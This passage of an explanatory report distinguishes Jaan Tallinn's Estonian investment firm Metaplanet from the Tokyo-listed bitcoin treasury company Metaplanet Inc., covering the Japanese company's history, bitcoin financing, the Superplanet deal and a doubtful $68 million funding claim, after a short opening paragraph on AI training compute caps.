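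He proposed then that governments cap the computing power a company may use to train a model. Setting that cap has become harder. An Anthropic co-founder said in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models had needed fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, so a limit at that level would not have affected most of them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a similar objection to limits based only on how well a model predicts text before its later training. Laboratories could respond by doing more of the later training, which he thinks may be riskier. The complete halt Tallinn now wants would avoid having to choose a number, but governments would still have to detect any company that kept training in secret.

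## How Metaplanet differs from the Japanese company Metaplanet Inc.

Most news stories about "Metaplanet" concern Metaplanet Inc., a company listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange that raises money from investors to buy bitcoin, so a search for Tallinn's firm often turns up facts about the Japanese company.

### From compact discs to bitcoin

Metaplanet Inc. began in June 1999 as Daiki Sound, which produced and sold music CDs and records in Kanagawa, near Tokyo. According to its annual securities report for 2025, *有価証券報告書* (2026), the company went public in 2004 and opened its first hotel in 2013. Simon Gerovich, now its chief executive, was then running a hotel business. In an interview quoted by the trading firm Presto (2025), he said his business bought a majority stake because being a public company would help it borrow from Japanese banks. The company became Red Planet Japan in 2014.

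Metaplanet Inc. took its name in February 2023, more than a year before it turned to bitcoin in April 2024. The new name kept the "planet" of Red Planet, which is enough to explain the choice. Tallinn's firm was using the name by 2020, when Kahn wrote about it. At the end of 2025, Metaplanet Inc. still had a small hotel business with 11 employees, compared with eight in its bitcoin business and another 16 serving the whole group.

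### How a bitcoin treasury company works

A bitcoin treasury company is a listed company that raises money mainly to buy and hold bitcoin. In 2025 Metaplanet Inc. took in ¥544 billion from financing, while its operations brought in less than ¥7 billion.

The process starts when Metaplanet Inc. sells securities. Besides ordinary shares, it sells warrants, which give the holder the right to buy new shares later. Its *第三者割当による第20回乃至第22回新株予約権* (2025) announced 5.55 million warrants, each giving the right to buy 100 shares, for Evo Fund, an investment fund in the Cayman Islands. The company also sells preferred shares, which pay a dividend and never have to be repaid. In September 2025 shareholders allowed it to raise up to ¥555 billion ($3.8 billion) from preferred shares, according to Bloomberg's *Metaplanet Holders Approve New Funding Tools to Buy Bitcoin* (2025).

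The company may not receive the full amount given in such an announcement. Japan IR's *Notice Regarding the Issuance of New Shares* (2026), a summary of a company notice, gives expected proceeds of about ¥20.7 billion from a sale of shares and warrants. But the 24.5 million shares, at ¥499 each, bring in only ¥12.2 billion, and nearly all the rest depends on whether the buyers use their warrants.

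Metaplanet Inc. then buys bitcoin. Its holdings grew from 1,761 to 35,102 bitcoins during 2025, and its *Notice of Additional Purchase of Bitcoin* (2026) reports that it bought another 5,075 in the first quarter of 2026, at an average of ¥12.5 million each.

Selling new shares also divides the bitcoin among more shares, so whether existing shareholders gain depends on the share price. Suppose a company has 100 bitcoins, 100 shares and no debt. If investors will pay the price of two bitcoins for a share, the company can sell ten new shares and buy 20 bitcoins, giving it 120 bitcoins for 110 shares, or about 1.09 per share. The old shareholders gain at the expense of the new ones, who paid the price of two bitcoins for a claim on 1.09. If a share sells for the price of only half a bitcoin, the company can buy just five bitcoins by selling ten new shares, and the bitcoin per share drops to about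 0.95. At that price the company would do better to sell five bitcoins and buy back ten shares, which would leave 95 bitcoins for 90 shares, or about 1.06 per share.

Metaplanet Inc. tracks this with a ratio called mNAV, the market's valuation of the whole company divided by the value of its bitcoin. Since October 2025, its policy has been to avoid selling ordinary shares when the ratio is below one and to consider buying them back instead. The ratio was below one in 2026. EconoTimes' *Metaplanet Drops 2026 Goal to Hold 100,000 Bitcoin, Keeps Long-Term Strategy* (2026) reports that, partly for that reason, the company bought less bitcoin than planned and cut its revenue forecast for the year from ¥16 billion to ¥6.5 billion.

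Most of that revenue comes from selling options, contracts that let a buyer who pays a fee trade bitcoin at an agreed price. The fees are small compared with changes in the value of the company's bitcoin. Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Revision of Earnings Guidance* (2026) gives a bitcoin valuation loss of ¥104.6 billion for 2025, almost twelve times that year's revenue. The company's net loss for the year was ¥95.0 billion, or about $600 million, mostly because the coins it still owned had fallen in price.

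Metaplanet's results probably depend on valuations too. Anyone can use bitcoin's public price to estimate Metaplanet Inc.'s gains and losses from its holdings, but nobody outside Metaplanet can do the same for its stakes in more than a hundred private companies.

### Superplanet and the possible sale of bitcoin

By August 2026 Metaplanet Inc. had about 43,000 bitcoins, the third-largest holding of any company, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. That month it agreed to take control of Super League Enterprise, an American company that sells advertising in video games such as Roblox. Super League had lost $20.7 million in 2025 on revenue of $11.3 million, but its shares traded on the Nasdaq. Metaplanet Inc.'s *Super League Enterprise, Inc.（Nasdaq：SLE）に対するビットコインの戦略投資に係る出資契約の締結* (2026) says the main purpose was to reach American investors. Super League, now renamed Superplanet, plans to raise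 money from them, mainly by selling preferred shares, and buy more bitcoin.

Metaplanet Inc. paid 2,100 bitcoins and $2.5 million in cash for its stake in Super League. The deal closed on 1 December and gave it 92.2% of the votes, according to EconoTimes' *Metaplanet Revises Bitcoin Policy to Allow Sales* (2026). The coins were worth about $132 million in mid-August and $170 million in mid-October, according to secwatch.observer's *Super League holders approve Metaplanet's 2,100 BTC ($170M) investment* (2026). At the price of about $50,500 per bitcoin that EconoTimes reported on 4 December, they were worth about $106 million.

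On the same day, Metaplanet Inc. changed its policy so that it could sell about 15% of the group's bitcoin, or roughly 6,600 coins. It did not commit to a sale or set a date. Money from a sale could fund share buybacks, which make sense when mNAV is below one, among other uses. But the coins the company held at the end of September had cost an average of ¥15.6 million each. At ¥160 to the dollar, the early December price was about ¥8.1 million, so selling then would have recovered only about half the average cost. The company also dropped its target of 100,000 bitcoins by the end of 2026 and the deadline for its larger target of 210,000, which would be 1% of all the bitcoins that can ever exist.

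### The two firms side by side

| | Metaplanet | Metaplanet Inc. |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Estonia | Japan |
| Legal form | Private limited company (OÜ) | Joint-stock company listed in Tokyo |
| Owners | Jaan Tallinn, almost entirely | Stock market investors |
| Source of capital | Probably Tallinn, and gains on investments | Shares, warrants, bonds and loans |
| What it buys | Mostly stakes in young technology companies | Mostly bitcoin |
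| Who runs it | Tallinn and Rauno Miljand | Simon Gerovich |
| What it must publish | Annual accounts, owners and board members | Detailed annual reports, regular results and prompt notices of important events |

No single investor dominates Metaplanet Inc. the way Tallinn dominates his firm. Capital Research and Management, an American fund manager, was its largest major shareholder until March 2026. A large issue of new shares then cut the fund manager's share of the votes from 10.18% to 9.32%, according to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Changes to Major Shareholders and the Largest Major Shareholder* (2026).

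Regia's register data and Metaplanet Inc.'s list of subsidiaries show no link between the two firms. Metaplanet Inc. owns no shares in Tallinn's firm. At the end of 2025 it had six subsidiaries: three in Florida, two in Tokyo and one in the British Virgin Islands. Gerovich is not on the board of Tallinn's firm, and Metaplanet Inc.'s *Establishment of U.S. Holding Subsidiary and Share Transfer* (2025) names neither Tallinn nor Miljand as a director of the Japanese company's main American subsidiary.

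These records would not reveal a small investment by Tallinn's firm in Metaplanet Inc. Anyone can buy the Japanese company's shares on the stock exchange, and Regia lists the Estonian firm's stakes only in Estonian companies. Still, a small holding would not give Tallinn's firm control of the Japanese company.

### Why people confuse them

Journalists usually leave out the "Inc.", so a headline about "Metaplanet's bitcoin" can easily seem to be about Tallinn's firm. A reader who knows that Tallinn once kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency may find that believable. Some headlines, such as Reuters' *Japanese bitcoin company Metaplanet names Eric Trump as advisor*, prevent the mistake by identifying the company as Japanese.

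The full legal names are almost as easy to mix up. The Florida subsidiary is named Metaplanet Holdings, Inc., which differs from Metaplanet Holdings OÜ only in the ending. This subsidiary made the Superplanet investment, and secwatch.observer calls it "Metaplanet Holdings", so a database that matches companies by name could attach the deal to Tallinn's firm.

The two firms' investments also overlap a little. Metaplanet backed Zama, an encryption company that does much of its work for blockchains, the shared digital ledgers on which bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies run. Someone who sees "Metaplanet" among Zama's investors could reasonably mistake it for the bitcoin company.

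The two companies became harder to tell apart in March 2026, when Metaplanet Inc. set up its own venture capital company, Metaplanet Ventures K.K. (a Japanese joint-stock company). It plans to invest ¥4 billion (about $25 million) over two to three years in businesses that support the use of bitcoin, according to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Establishment of MetaPlanet Ventures Inc* (2026). The Block's *Metaplanet launches VC and asset management subsidiaries, bets on Japanese stablecoin JPYC* reports a first pledge of ¥400 million (about $2.5 million) to JPYC, which issues a digital currency tied to the yen. That amount is well within the range of Tallinn's usual investments, so the size of a deal does not show which firm made it.

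A start-up that named "Metaplanet" as an investor before March 2026 probably meant the Estonian firm, although Metaplanet Inc. had already invested in an American company, Mercury Digital Assets Technologies, in February 2023. For later deals, only the investor's full name or a statement from one of the companies reliably shows which firm invested.

In March 2026, Metaplanet Inc. also announced an American asset manager that would offer bitcoin investment products. Unlike the Florida holding company, this business could have a reason to file with the American regulator as an investment adviser, so it is another possible owner of the adviser number that Altss gives for Tallinn's firm, if the number was issued after the announcement.

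### The doubtful $68 million

Signalbase's *Metaplanet Secures $68 Million Funding to Support Deep Technology Investments*, an entry in a database for sales staff, describes the $68 million as Metaplanet's "latest funding round". Its description of the company clearly fits the Estonian firm, because it repeats the firm's own founding year and its totals for start-ups and exits. But the article gives no investor, date or source for the $68 million.

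A funding round would normally have brought in new shareholders, but Metaplanet had no significant outside shareholder in June 2025. Tallinn had little need for $68 million from outside investors. He could have provided the money himself, as he probably had before, but then the deal would not be evidence of the "increasing investor confidence" that Signalbase describes. Metaplanet could also have borrowed the money, though a loan is not usually called a funding round.

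Alternatively, the database may have attached one of Metaplanet Inc.'s many fundraisings to the wrong company. None of those described above matches. The sale announced in January 2026 was worth roughly $130 million in total, or $80 million for the shares alone, and a bond issue in October 2026 raised ¥52 billion, about $325 million. At the exchange rate in Bloomberg's report of September 2025, $68 million was about ¥9.9 billion, close to a round ¥10 billion. That might point to a Japanese deal, but the evidence is weak because many amounts are close to a round number in some currency.

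The $68 million claim therefore remains unsupported, and a mix-up with Metaplanet Inc. is only one possible explanation. A dated announcement from either company would help settle the question, as would the notes to Metaplanet's accounts for the relevant year, if the entry gave one.

### How to tell which firm a source means

Metaplanet's legal name ends in OÜ, and its code in the Estonian business register is 11210545. Its website address ends in .com, while Metaplanet Inc.'s ends in .jp. Tallinn's firm has no stock code, while Metaplanet Inc. has the Tokyo stock code 3350 and the American trading symbol MTPLF.
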